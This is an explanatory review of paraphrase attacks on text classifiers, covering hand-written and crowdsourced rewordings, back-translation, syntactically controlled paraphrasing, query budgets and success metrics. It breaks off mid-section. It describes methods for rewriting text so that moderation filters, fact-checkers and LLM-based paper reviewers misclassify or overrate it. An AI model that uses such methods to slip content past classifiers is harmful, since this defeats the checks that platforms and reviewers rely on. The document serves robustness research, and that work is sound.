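# Paraphrase attacks on text classifiers, from hand-written test sets to style transfer

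## What is a paraphrase attack, and how does it differ from changing single words?

A text classifier is a program that assigns text to one of a fixed set of categories. Spam filters are text classifiers, as are systems that flag hate speech or sort news by topic. In a paraphrase attack, the attacker rewrites a whole sentence so that it keeps its meaning for a human reader but the classifier puts it in the wrong category. An attacker might do this to get a banned post past a moderation filter. Researchers mostly do it to find out whether a classifier that scores well on ordinary test data responds to what a text means or only to the wording in its training data.

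*Mind the Style of Text!* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2021) defines the idea formally. F is the target classifier, which many papers call the "victim model", and x is a text with true label y that F classifies correctly, so F(x) = y. The attacker turns x into a text x′ such that F(x′) ≠ y, although the true label of x′ is still y. Such an x′ is called an adversarial example. The hard part is keeping the true label the same. Rewriting praise as abuse can change a sentiment classifier's output from "positive" to "negative", but the attack has then failed because the new output is correct. Running F shows whether its output has changed, but human readers have to judge whether the true label has changed, and automatic checks only approximate their judgment.

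Attackers can change a text at the level of characters, words or whole sentences. Here is a short negative film review, altered at each level:

| What changes | Text |
|---|---|
| Nothing (original) | This is an infuriating film. |
| A character | This is an infur1ating film. |
| A word | This is an infuriating movie. |
| The whole sentence | How dreadful this movie is. |

The original and the full rewrite come from Qi and colleagues, who use them to illustrate a classifier that labels the original negative and the rewrite positive. A character attack changes spelling in ways that readers correct almost without noticing. A word-substitution attack replaces single words with near-synonyms and keeps the sentence structure. A paraphrase attack can also change the grammar, word order and length. One way to produce such paraphrases is style transfer, which rewrites a text in the style of the Bible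 or a tweet, for example, while keeping its content. In *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) survey character and word attacks together (a token is one of the units into which a model splits its input). They also separate these attacks from paraphrasing and style transfer because character and word attacks leave the syntactic structure unchanged.

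### What counts as the same meaning

It is unclear whether the rewritten film review counts as a paraphrase, because "dreadful" does not strictly follow from "infuriating". A documentary about a wrongful conviction, for example, can be both infuriating and excellent.

Nighojkar and Licato (2021), in *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task*, offer a strict test called mutual implication, under which two sentences mean the same if and only if each entails the other. They take the idea from inferentialism, the view in the philosophy of language that a statement's meaning lies in what follows from it and what it follows from. Rewriting "The film is long and dull" as "The film is dull" fails the test because the rewrite drops a claim and so does not entail the original. If a rewrite adds a claim, the original does not entail the rewrite. To automate the test, researchers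 use a natural language inference model, which labels a pair of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral, and run it in both directions. *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack* (2024) builds an estimate of this kind into the training of a paraphraser, a model that rewords sentences.

Mutual implication is a hard standard to meet, even for people. Nighojkar and Licato paid participants to rewrite sentences, keeping the meaning but changing the structure as much as possible, and the inference model rejected 35% of the 5,007 attempts. Some of those rejections will be the model's errors.

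A weaker requirement is that only the task label stay the same. In *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024) attacked a classifier of financial news that correctly rated this sentence negative: "The net sales decreased to EUR 49.8 million from EUR 59.9 million." One successful rewrite was: "Net sales were limited to EUR 49.8 million from EUR 59." The rewrite is arguably still bad news, so the label stays the same, but one of the figures has changed and neither sentence entails the other.

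A change can also preserve a passage's meaning but alter its correct label. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) imagine a classifier that separates Modern from Early Modern English, where changing "why" to "wherefore" has this effect. Keeping the meaning and keeping the label are therefore separate requirements, and many researchers impose both. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced the widely used word-substitution attack TextFooler, requires that human readers give the altered text the same label, that it mean the same as the source, and that it look natural and grammatical. How much the two requirements differ depends on the task. In fact-checking, the label depends on exactly what a sentence claims, so a rewrite that shifts the claim may change the label. In sentiment analysis, a rewrite can drop half the content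 of a complaint and still keep its negative label.

### What the attacker can see

An attacker with white-box access knows the classifier's internals and can calculate which small changes to the input would change the output most. An attacker with black-box access sees only what the classifier returns for a query. Moraffah and Liu (2024), in *Exploiting Class Probabilities for Black-box Sentence-level Attacks*, further divide black-box access by whether the attacker gets class probabilities, only labels, or no feedback.

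An attacker can learn more from a classifier's probabilities than from its labels alone. Suppose a rewrite moves a classifier from 98% "positive" to 61%. An attacker who sees the probabilities knows that this rewrite is worth developing, while one who sees only labels gets "positive" both times and learns only that the rewrite failed. An attacker with no feedback has to write paraphrases without knowing whether any of them work. Still, probabilities don't always help much. Moraffah and Liu tested two versions of an existing attack called MAYA on the same news classifier, and it succeeded on 75.2% of inputs with probabilities and 71.3% with labels alone. But MAYA uses the probabilities only to pick the best of a ready-made set of rewrites. Moraffah and Liu's own attack uses them to search for new rewrites, and it succeeded on 81.2% of inputs.

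Researchers disagree about what kind of access to a classifier an attacker realistically has. Moraffah and Liu say that access to probabilities is the most common case, and point to commercial services such as Microsoft's Azure. Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, argue that real deployments return only a yes or a no. They seem to have different products in mind. A service sold to developers may well return scores, while someone whose post is deleted learns only that it is gone. Researchers also define the labels for these settings differently. Roth and colleagues (2024) note that their attack, which needs probabilities, is "grey-box" under some definitions and "black-box" under others.

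### Success rate, validity and query budget

Suppose a classifier labels 100 film reviews correctly, and an attacker may submit up to 50 rewrites of each. This limit on queries per input is called the query budget. If the attacker finds a rewrite that changes the classifier's output for 80 of the reviews, the attack success rate is 80%. If human readers then judge that 40 of those 80 rewrites still express the original opinion, the validity is 50%. The attack has therefore produced real adversarial examples for only 40 of the 100 reviews (0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4), but paper abstracts tend to report the attack success rate.

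Some papers report accuracy after the attack instead. If the 100 reviews were the ones the classifier got right out of 110, its accuracy falls from 91% to 18%, because it still classifies 20 of the 110 correctly.

An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without its query budget. If each rewrite has a 5% chance of changing the output, independently of the others, then ten tries succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and fifty tries with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Real rewrites of one sentence resemble each other, so extra tries help less than this, but they still help. In published work, Qi and colleagues allowed 50 queries per input, while Bethany and colleagues allowed 10. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, also chose 50, because social media platforms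 reportedly accept between 10 and 100 posts a day from one user.

Most results come with two automatic scores. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text word by word, so ordinary fluent prose scores low and garbled prose scores high. A sentence-similarity score compares vectors that represent two sentences, usually by the cosine of the angle between them, and is high when the sentences are alike. Neither score shows whether the meaning is the same. Nighojkar and Licato stress that sentences with high similarity scores can differ in meaning. Morris and colleagues give an example in which Shakespeare's "summer's day" becomes "winter's day", which changes the meaning of the line with a single word.

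### BERT and two standard datasets

The most common target in these experiments is BERT, a language model from 2018. Google trained it to predict masked-out words in a very large body of unlabelled text. Researchers turn it into a classifier by fine-tuning it, which means continuing the training on labelled examples of the task. The version that Qi and colleagues attacked has 110 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

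Two datasets, SST-2 and AG's News, recur. SST-2, drawn from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, consists of positive and negative sentences from film reviews. They average 19 words, with 6,920 for training and 1,821 for testing. AG's News consists of short news items on four topics (world, sports, business, and science and technology). These average 38 words, with more than 100,000 for training and 7,600 for testing. Qi and colleagues' fine-tuned BERT correctly classifies 91.7% of the SST-2 test sentences and 91.2% of the news items. The verdict of a film review may rest on one adjective or on irony, while the topic of a news item usually shows in several words, such as the names of teams or companies. A faithful rewrite has to keep most of those words, so one would expect the news items to be harder to attack by rewording.

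### Why rewrite the whole sentence?

Replacing single words can be enough to fool a classifier. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) cut the accuracy of a fine-tuned BERT on AG's News from 94.2% to 10.6% this way. The attack masks each word in turn, queries the classifier, and ranks the words by how far the score of the correct label drops. It then works down the ranking, trying replacements that another copy of BERT generates, until the label changes.

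For news items averaging 43 words, the attack needed 213 queries to the classifier per item, compared with 357 for TextFooler and 3,495 for an older method based on a genetic algorithm. Ranking the words alone takes about one query per word, so longer texts need more queries. On fake-news articles averaging 885 words, the same three attacks needed 1,558, 4,403 and 28,508 queries. A platform would block the account long before it made that many. *Searching for a Search Method* (2020) compared the search procedures behind such attacks and found that the best one depends on how many queries the attacker can make.

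Swapping words one at a time also leaves the sentence structure fixed, so it cannot turn a statement into an exclamation or move a clause to the front. A classifier could withstand every synonym swap and still fail on an unfamiliar construction, and a word-substitution attack would not reveal this. Even small changes can alter the meaning. In one TextFooler example that Morris and colleagues reproduce, a film that delivers a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" becomes one that delivers a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

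Whole-sentence rewriting also has a weakness: it changes a lot of text at once, and many of the changes don't help the attack. Przybyła and colleagues found in early trials that unedited rewrites from language models were usually not much use as adversarial examples. They therefore split each rewrite into phrase-sized changes (such as "rise of" to "surge in") and applied these step by step, so their attack falls between single-word substitution and whole-sentence rewriting. A small query count per input can also be misleading, because it leaves out queries made during training. Once trained against a classifier, the paraphraser built by Roth and colleagues (2024) produces a rewrite in milliseconds, but the training took many queries.

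### From 2018 to 2026

Machine-made paraphrase attacks effectively began with Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*. They trained a paraphraser on more than 50 million sentence pairs and let the user choose the grammatical form of the output. The pairs came from back-translation, which produces a paraphrase by way of another language, in this case Czech. Gan and Ng (2019), in *Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing*, rewrote 56 questions by hand to mislead question-answering systems. Word-substitution attacks, including TextFooler and BERT-ATTACK, then dominated until 2021, when Qi and colleagues used a ready-made style-transfer model to attack classifiers.

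In 2024 several groups, including Moraffah and Liu, used the classifier's output to guide the rewriting. Roth and colleagues (2024) knew of no earlier attempt to fine-tune a pretrained paraphraser for attacks. The closest earlier work they named was by Gan and Ng, who wrote their paraphrases by hand, and Qi and colleagues, who used their style-transfer model without tuning it. But *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack*, dated a few months before their paper, had also trained a paraphraser against a classifier by reinforcement learning.

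Later attacks used large language models to do the rewriting. Przybyła and colleagues prompted models of one to nine billion parameters to rephrase propaganda and false claims, and *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) uses language models as both attackers and targets. Kaneko (2026), in *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, paraphrased passages of research papers to raise the scores that language models gave the papers in peer review. The target in that case was not a classifier in the narrow sense. In April 2026, Bethany and colleagues attacked fact-checking systems with two language-model agents. One rewrote the claim, and the other revised the first agent's instructions after each failure.

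In October 2026, *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) again tested human attackers, this time alongside the language model Llama 3.3. Both reworded statements to change the verdict of an automatic lie detector built on a newer relative of BERT. Both had up to ten attempts and saw the detector's probabilities. The researchers discarded the 70 human rewrites that fitted summaries of the original stories worst. Among the rest, people made 52.2% of true statements look deceptive, compared with 4.2% for the model, but the model made 90.6% of lies look true, compared with 52.7% for people.

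## What did paraphrases written by hand reveal?

Gan and Ng suspected that question-answering systems match words instead of following the meaning of a question, and they wrote their 56 questions to exploit this weakness. They attacked three systems trained on SQuAD, a dataset of questions that crowd workers wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. Each system takes a question and a passage and returns a stretch of the passage as its answer.

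Such a system resembles a text classifier. For every word in the passage, it estimates the probability that the answer starts there and the probability that it ends there, then uses these to pick a stretch of text. It therefore makes two classifications, with positions in the passage as the categories. Unlike the two fixed categories of a sentiment classifier, these change with each passage. The passage also often contains a wrong answer of the right type, such as a second date, which an attacker can try to make the system choose. Because an answer can be partly right, researchers report two scores: exact match, the share of answers identical to a reference answer, and F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words.

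### The Doctor Who question

One SQuAD passage about the television series *Doctor Who* contains two years. According to the passage, 826 instalments "have been televised since 1963", and the makers began filming for HDTV with a special in 2009. The model's answer to the original question, "In what year did Doctor Who begin being shown in HDTV?", was 2009, which is correct.

To reword the question, Gan and Ng found another year in the passage, 1963, and used the words next to it. The new question was "Since what year has Doctor Who been televised in HDTV?", and the model's answer changed to 1963. Both questions ask for the same year, and few people would think anything was broadcast in HDTV in 1963. But "since" and "been televised" now match the sentence about 1963, and "HDTV" is the only informative word that still matches the sentence about 2009.

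Gan and Ng went through SQuAD's development questions, which are separate from its training data, and did the same wherever the passage contained a wrong answer of the right type with usable words nearby. An attacker could use this method without access to the system, because it requires only the question and the passage.

They tried the results on BERT, which had already outscored people on SQuAD, and on two older systems, DrQA and BiDAF. Since there are only 56 questions, the exact-match percentages convert neatly into counts:

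| System | Correct, original wording | Correct, reworded | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 46 of 56 (82.14%) | 32 of 56 (57.14%) | 14 |
| DrQA | 40 of 56 (71.43%) | 22 of 56 (39.29%) | 18 |
| BiDAF | 42 of 56 (75.00%) | 17 of 56 (30.36%) | 25 |

BERT's 25-point drop comes to 14 questions, which is still too many to attribute to chance. The evidence would be weakest if BERT had also got right all ten questions it missed before, which would mean it got 24 others newly wrong. Even then, chance alone would produce a split at least that lopsided only about one time in 40.

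The size of the drop is much less certain. With 56 questions, a score of 57% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The questions also aren't a random sample, because Gan and Ng kept only those whose passages contained a wrong answer that a model might pick, and they don't report how many questions they looked at. They don't describe any outside check that each reworded question still has its original answer, although anyone can read all 56 in a few minutes and judge.

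For their second test set, a machine paraphraser reworded SQuAD questions without using wrong answers to set traps. Two crowd workers rated each rewording, and the set kept the 1,062 that both judged to mean the same as the original. On these, BERT's F1 fell only from 90.78 to 87.63, whereas on the 56 hand-written questions it fell from 89.31 to 63.18. Measured by exact match, BERT answered 40 fewer of the 1,062 questions correctly after rewording, DrQA 22 fewer and BiDAF 42 fewer.

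Those losses are small, but very slight changes in wording can cause them. Gan and Ng give the example of a question about what "was happening to" subscriber numbers elsewhere in Europe. Changing the phrase to "was going on with" changed the model's answer from "flattened", which was correct, to "growth".

The traps may not explain the whole difference between the two sets, because the sets also differ in how far their wording departs from the originals. Gan and Ng discarded any machine rewording that scored below 0.95 on an automatic similarity measure, so the 1,062 questions stay close to the originals, but they rewrote the 56 more freely. A cleaner comparison would need free rewordings that avoid the traps, which neither set has.

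### Matching words instead of meaning

Gan and Ng attribute the failures to string matching. In their account, a system trained on SQuAD finds the part of the passage that shares the most words with the question and returns something nearby of the expected type, such as a year for "what year" or a person for "who". They took the idea from earlier work, including an experiment in which Jia and Liang misled such systems by adding a distracting sentence to the end of a passage. Those added sentences were unnatural, whereas somebody might really ask the reworded questions.

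The 56 questions fit this diagnosis but can't establish it alone, since a free rewording might confuse a system for other reasons. Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested it under more controlled conditions in *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*. They built two versions of each of several thousand SQuAD items, one that a system could answer using a shortcut and one that required it to recognise that two different wordings meant the same thing. The shortcuts included picking the only item of the right type and picking the sentence that shared the question's words. They then varied how many of the training questions allowed the shortcut.

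With the shortcut based on answer type, BiDAF reached an F1 of 69% on hard questions when it trained only on hard questions, but 55% when 90% of its training questions allowed the shortcut. One hard question asked when Luther graduated, and the passage gave 1501 as the year he entered university and 1506 as the year he received his master's degree. BiDAF connected "graduate" with "received his master's degree" when it trained only on hard questions, but not when more than 70% of its training questions were easy. BERT also learned the shortcut sooner than it learned to answer the hard questions, reaching an F1 of 90% on its training data after 250 steps with the easy versions and 350 with the hard ones. Results for word overlap followed the same pattern.

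So even a fairly simple system can learn to recognise paraphrases if doing so helps it on its training data. However, Lai and colleagues made their rewordings by back-translation, and 6 of the 36 hard questions they sampled did not require recognising a paraphrase. Their finding still makes it plausible that the systems learned to match strings from SQuAD itself. Gan and Ng had reasoned similarly and retrained all three systems on reworded questions, which recovered part of the loss.

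Researchers kept using both test sets. *Improving the Robustness of QA Models to Challenge Sets* (2020) includes them among twelve such sets. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) used them to test 19 newer models with between 60 million and 13 billion parameters. The best F1 was 85.9 on the hand-written questions, up from BERT's 63.18, and 92.6 on the machine-made ones. The model that scored 85.9 did 8.1 points better on ordinary SQuAD questions. On a set of 56, that gap amounts to four or five questions, so by 2023 the set was too small to reveal much about the strongest systems.

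### Paying people to reword

Nighojkar and Licato targeted paraphrase detectors, which are text classifiers that label pairs of sentences as paraphrases or not. A detector that relies on shared words should fail on two sentences that mean the same thing but have few words in common. They called the job of writing such pairs the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task and hired crowd workers to do it.

Besides asking for the same meaning in as different a structure as possible, the instructions warned that merely swapping in a synonym would probably earn nothing. The pay for a rewrite, in dollars, was:

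reward = mi / (1 + e^(5·BLEURT))²

Here mi is 1 if the two sentences imply each other and 0 if they don't. BLEURT is an automatic similarity score that its makers tuned to human ratings. It usually lies between −2.2 and 1.1, and is higher for sentences that are more alike. For a rewrite that keeps the meaning, the formula gives:

| BLEURT | Calculation | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 / (1 + 0.0067)² | 99 cents |
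| 0 | 1 / (1 + 1)² | 25 cents |
| 0.5 | 1 / (1 + 12.18)² | 0.6 cents |

A rewrite earned nothing if it changed the meaning or had a BLEURT score above 0.5. Nighojkar and Licato counted any other rewrite as a pass. Pay rose fastest as the score fell from 0 to −0.5, going from 25 cents to 85, so workers had good reason to keep revising a rewrite that already passed.

The workers could press a button to see what a draft would earn, and every draft they checked went into the dataset. This produced 5,007 attempts at 1,631 source sentences, about three per sentence. Of the attempts, 2,659 (53.10%) passed, and 1,231 of the source sentences (75.48%) had at least one passing attempt. If each attempt had passed or failed independently, three tries per sentence would have produced a success for about 90% of the sentences, so the failures probably cluster on sentences that are hard to reword, though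 an uneven number of tries would also lower the figure. Of the 2,348 failed attempts, 1,775 failed because the paraphrase and its source did not imply each other, and 573 because they were too similar. A machine paraphraser that Nighojkar and Licato trained on the same reward passed on fewer than one attempt in ten.

All these figures depend on the inference model, which replaced human judgment of whether the two sentences implied each other. It was a large version of RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained successor to BERT, which its developers had tuned on several natural language inference datasets. The model accepted "Fracture a leg!" as equivalent to "Break a leg!". It also rejected one of the machine's rewrites for adding "Florida" after "Fort Lauderdale", although the city is in Florida. Because workers could test repeated drafts, they were to some extent searching for sentences that this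 particular model would accept, and a rewrite that exploited one of its mistakes paid as well as a genuine paraphrase. The 53.10% is therefore the rate at which people satisfied two automatic scores. It is unknown how many of the passing rewrites other people would accept as paraphrases.

The detector was a smaller RoBERTa trained on pairs of tweets. Its main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing. The detector scored 0.222 on the workers' pairs, which Nighojkar and Licato describe as barely better than random. But it scored only 0.358 on the test pairs of an older and more ordinary paraphrase collection, so it was a weak classifier even without an attack.

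The detector's F1 on the workers' pairs was 0.746. (F1 combines the share of true paraphrases a detector finds with the share of its "yes" answers that are right.) That is lower than the 0.784 the paper gives for "random" prediction, which is actually the score a detector would get by answering "paraphrase" every time, since 64.55% of the pairs carry that label.

### Pairs that share words and differ in meaning

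A detector that relies on shared words should also make the opposite mistake, accepting two sentences as paraphrases because they contain the same words in a different order. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) tested for this in *PAWS*. Their standard example is "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York", which use the same words but describe trips in opposite directions.

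Zhang and colleagues generated such pairs with a program that swapped words of the same kind within a sentence, such as two places or two adjectives, and kept the result if a language model rated it about as natural as the original. Swapping usually changes the meaning, so they used back-translation to produce true paraphrases that also reuse the same words. Human annotators then corrected or rejected awkward sentences from the word swaps, and five raters judged whether each pair meant the same. The final collection, PAWS, has 108,463 pairs. A machine wrote the sentences and people labelled them, the reverse of the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task. This makes the PAWS labels more trustworthy, especially as Zhang and colleagues used only pairs on which at least four of the five raters agreed.

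BERT trained on pairs of questions from the website Quora classified 90.5% of ordinary Quora pairs correctly, but only 33.5% of the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. About 31% of those PAWS pairs are true paraphrases, so a classifier that always answered "yes" would get about 31% right, and BERT was evidently doing something close to that. Adding PAWS pairs to its training data raised its score to 85.0%. In 2023, the best result that Gupta and colleagues found for newer models trained on Quora pairs was 50.9%, still lower than the score from always answering "no".

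The two datasets together support the string-matching diagnosis better than either does alone, because reliance on shared words explains a detector's failures on both. If it were simply too cautious, that could explain its failures on the crowd workers' pairs but not on PAWS, where it is too lenient.

Training on an adversarial set such as PAWS can produce a detector that scores well on similar pairs but poorly on other kinds. For *PARAPHRASUS*, Michail, Clematide and Opitz (2024) trained a multilingual relative of RoBERTa on PAWS and tested it on ten datasets. The model made errors on only 15.2% of pairs in PAWS-X, a multilingual version of PAWS. But it also labelled 46.6% of pairs as paraphrases in a set that contained none, where human raters had scored the sentences as at most moderately similar. They also tested Llama 3 8B, a general-purpose language model, by simply asking it whether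 two sentences were paraphrases. It was wrong on 44.7% of PAWS-X but only 12.9% of the other set. A likely reason is that every PAWS pair has high word overlap, so a model trained only on PAWS gets no practice at rejecting sentences whose words differ.

### Entailment, and the cost of writing by hand

More recent test sets apply rewording to natural language inference, also known as textual entailment. In *Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models*, Verma, Lal and colleagues (2023) assembled 1,126 reworded pairs. A machine wrote the rewordings, and people checked them. After crowd workers had approved the sentences as similar in meaning, the researchers removed a further 52 pairs, about 4%, because the rewording might have changed whether one sentence followed from the other.

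Rewording the pairs changed RoBERTa's prediction on 7.99% of them, BERT's on 9.50% and GPT-3's on 10.12%. RoBERTa's accuracy fell only slightly, from 83.83% to 82.59%, because some of the changes corrected wrong predictions. Rewording overturned 5.5% of RoBERTa's initially correct predictions, which is the figure most like an attack success rate. The rewordings were not meant to fool the model, and each pair got only one.

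Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, had people write 7,782 rewordings of 1,000 problems. These rewordings were also not meant to make models fail. The problems come from two tasks related to textual entailment. In one, the model has to say whether a new fact makes a conclusion more or less likely. For example, if a woman throws a bowling ball and the conclusion is that she is getting a strike, learning that the ball falls in the gutter makes the conclusion less likely. In the other task, the model picks the better of two explanations for a pair of events.

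With about eight wordings per problem, Srikanth and colleagues could measure consistency, the probability that a model is right on two wordings of a problem or wrong on both. If θ is the share of a problem's wordings that the model gets right, consistency is the average of θ² + (1 − θ)² over all problems. Two models that are both 80% accurate would score about the same on an ordinary test set, which has one wording per problem, but their consistency can differ. Suppose one gets every wording right on 80 problems out of 100 and every wording wrong on the other 20, so its consistency is 1. If the other gets four out of five wordings right on every problem, its consistency is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

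RoBERTa's consistency ranged from 86.3% to 91.9% across the four datasets. On the dataset that includes the bowling problem, its accuracy was 84.6% and its consistency was 90.1%. It follows that wording accounts for about 38% of the variation in whether RoBERTa answers correctly, and the choice of problem accounts for the rest. But consistency means little without accuracy. A primitive model that only counted words and short phrases was 100% consistent at choosing explanations, but only about as accurate as random guessing.

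Srikanth and colleagues required only that a rewording keep the label and fit the situation. They accepted "The man saved 10% with a coupon" for "The man got a discount", although the second does not imply the first. They tried checking the rewordings with inference models, as Nighojkar and Licato had, but found the models too strict, so one of the researchers checked every rewording by hand. They also collected 7,295 machine-made rewordings of the same problems, and the human ones differed more from the originals in both vocabulary and grammar. On three of the four datasets, RoBERTa was less consistent on the human rewordings than on the machine-made ones. Tests that use only machine-made paraphrases may therefore overstate a classifier's consistency, or at least they did with the paraphrasers of that time.

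Handwritten paraphrases work best for showing that a particular failure exists. A few dozen questions were enough to show that a system that outscored people on SQuAD could get a plain question wrong because of two borrowed words, and readers can check that the question is fair. Measuring how often ordinary rewording causes errors takes thousands of examples that nobody selected for difficulty, and few research groups can write and check that many by hand. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) used machine paraphrases for its 53,966 benchmark questions because manual paraphrasing was considered infeasible at that scale. *RoParQ* (2025), which tests whether language models answer reworded questions consistently, also uses paraphrases written by commercial models. Larger models were generally more consistent, but gaps remained.

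## How can a machine paraphraser fool a classifier without being trained to?

Almost any machine paraphraser can be used to attack a classifier, and it can reword thousands of sentences with no extra human work. The attacker has it produce several rewrites of a sentence, runs the classifier on each, and keeps one that the classifier gets wrong. The attacker uses the classifier's output only to select rewrites. The paraphraser stays fixed and would produce the same rewrites for any classifier, so the attacker's chances depend on how many rewrites there are to test and how much they differ.

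Back-translation is the easiest source of rewrites. Translation systems rank many possible outputs, so the attacker can test the ten most probable instead of only the top one. *Improving Robustness of Task Oriented Dialog Systems* (2019) used this method to find rewordings that made dialogue systems fail. It used two translation systems and two intermediate languages, Czech and Spanish, to get more variety.

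Back-translation mostly changes single words. In one film review that Iyyer and colleagues back-translated, "frailty" became "weakness" and "ruthlessness" became "recklessness", but the sentence kept its structure.

### Paraphrasing to a template

Iyyer and colleagues built a syntactically controlled paraphrase network, SCPN. The user supplies a sentence and a target syntactic structure, and the network generates a paraphrase with that structure.

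Training the paraphraser required pairs of sentences that mean the same but differ in structure. More than 50 million pairs came from *ParaNMT-50M* (2017), a corpus built from Czech sentences that already had English translations. Each pair consists of the existing translation and a new machine translation of the same Czech sentence. Most of the Czech came from a collection whose sentences vary more in structure than those in, for example, the proceedings of the European Parliament.

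Iyyer and colleagues then ran a parser, a program that divides a sentence into a tree of nested phrases. For "She drove home.", the top of the tree is the sentence (S). The level below holds a noun phrase (NP, "She"), a verb phrase (VP, "drove home") and the full stop, and the lower levels hold smaller phrases and parts of speech. In training, the network received one sentence of a pair and the tree of the other, and learned to produce that other sentence. Because the parser supplied the trees, nobody had to label the changes in structure by hand.

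Few users would want to write out a whole tree, so SCPN accepts a template, which is the tree's top two levels. But when the researchers gave the template directly to the paraphraser, it lost much of the meaning and wrote short, formulaic sentences. It seemed to need the lower levels to get the length and the order of clauses right. So they trained a second network, the parse generator, to fill in those levels.

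Here is how the system handles the film-review sentence "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer":

1. The parser finds a noun phrase ("there") followed by a verb phrase (everything else).
2. The attacker picks a template, in this case a prepositional phrase, a comma, a noun phrase and a verb phrase.
3. The parse generator takes the original tree and the template and produces a complete target tree.
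4. The paraphraser writes a sentence to fit that tree: "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure."
5. Two filters discard the rewrite if it shares too few short word sequences with the original, or if vectors representing the two sentences are too far apart. This one passes.
6. The attacker runs the classifier, which got the original right and gets the rewrite wrong.

The tree enters the fourth step through one extra input. The network writes word by word, and its internal state at word t is

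h_t = LSTM([w_{t−1}; a_t; z_t])

where w_{t−1} is the previous word, a_t is a summary of the original sentence and z_t is a summary of the target tree. Both summaries give most weight to whatever is relevant at that point. LSTM stands for "long short-term memory", an older type of neural network that processes text in order. Without z_t, the network gave 38.6% of its outputs the same template as the input.

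Only 51.6% of SCPN's paraphrases matched the requested template exactly, though many of the others differed by a single phrase. Some templates also don't suit some sentences. Given a question template, SCPN turned "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes" into "can i get a good burglar when the time comes?"

### Twice as many broken sentences

Iyyer and colleagues tested their attack on bidirectional LSTMs, which read a sentence in both directions. They trained one on film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) and another on SICK, a collection of short, simple sentence pairs labelled for entailment. For each example, they sampled ten of the twenty most common templates. They counted an example as broken if the classifier got the original right and at least one paraphrase wrong. SCPN's paraphrases broke 41.8% of the SST examples and 33.8% of the SICK examples,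 while the ten most probable back-translations broke 20.2% and 20.4%.

These percentages appear to be shares of all held-out examples, including those the classifier already got wrong. Its accuracy on SST was about 83%, so SCPN would have fooled it on roughly half of the sentences it classified correctly. An attacker who could try only one rewrite per sentence would succeed less often. If one in ten rewrites worked for each broken sentence, a randomly chosen rewrite would succeed about 4% of the time.

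Syntactic variety is the most likely reason for SCPN's lead. A translation system's ten best outputs tend to be near-copies of each other, so they give far fewer than ten separate chances to fool the classifier. SCPN's ten templates produce sentences that differ much more. An LSTM also processes a sentence in order, so moving a clause to the front can change the result even if every word stays the same. The researchers tried to get more variety from back-translation with a search method that favours dissimilar outputs, but crowd workers judged 49% of the results not to be paraphrases at all.

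The ratings don't support the alternative explanation that SCPN broke more sentences because its paraphrases were worse. Crowd workers found no paraphrase relation in 18.3% of SCPN's rewrites and 17.7% of the back-translations, and on SST they judged more of SCPN's successful attacks to be valid. But a paraphraser can fool a classifier without much variety, since back-translation changed little besides vocabulary and still broke a fifth of each dataset.

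SCPN also fooled a fine-tuned BERT in Moraffah and Liu's tests, succeeding on 63.4% of AG's News items, 48.2% of Yelp reviews and 38.2% of IMDB film reviews. The news figure looks suspiciously high, because classifying news by topic should be hard to attack by rewording. SCPN's news rewrites had an average similarity score of 0.58, against 0.72 for Moraffah and Liu's own attack, so many of them may have lost the words that show the topic. In *Adversarial GLUE*, a benchmark of adversarial examples, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) report that SCPN succeeded on 65.37% of SST-2 sentences against BERT and RoBERTa models, but on only 6.88% after they had filtered the rewrites. Changes in meaning explain only part of that drop, because they also discarded rewrites that failed to fool all of their models.

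Moraffah and Liu also compared ways of using the classifier's output with paraphrases from the same kind of generator. On IMDB, paraphrases chosen without feedback succeeded on 38.2% of reviews. Checking the classifier's labels raised this to 42.9%, and choosing by its probabilities raised it to 54.7%. The gap between labels and probabilities is puzzling because IMDB has only two labels. If any rewrite in a fixed pool fools the classifier, the one with the lowest probability for the correct label must fool it too, so checking every rewrite's label would succeed on the same reviews. The two searches presumably also differed in how many rewrites they examined.

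### Turning paraphrases into rules

SCPN has to start afresh with every sentence. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, looked for small rewrites that cause errors on many inputs. They began by back-translating each sentence through Portuguese and French, and scored each rewrite x′ of a sentence x as follows:

S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′|x) / P(x|x))

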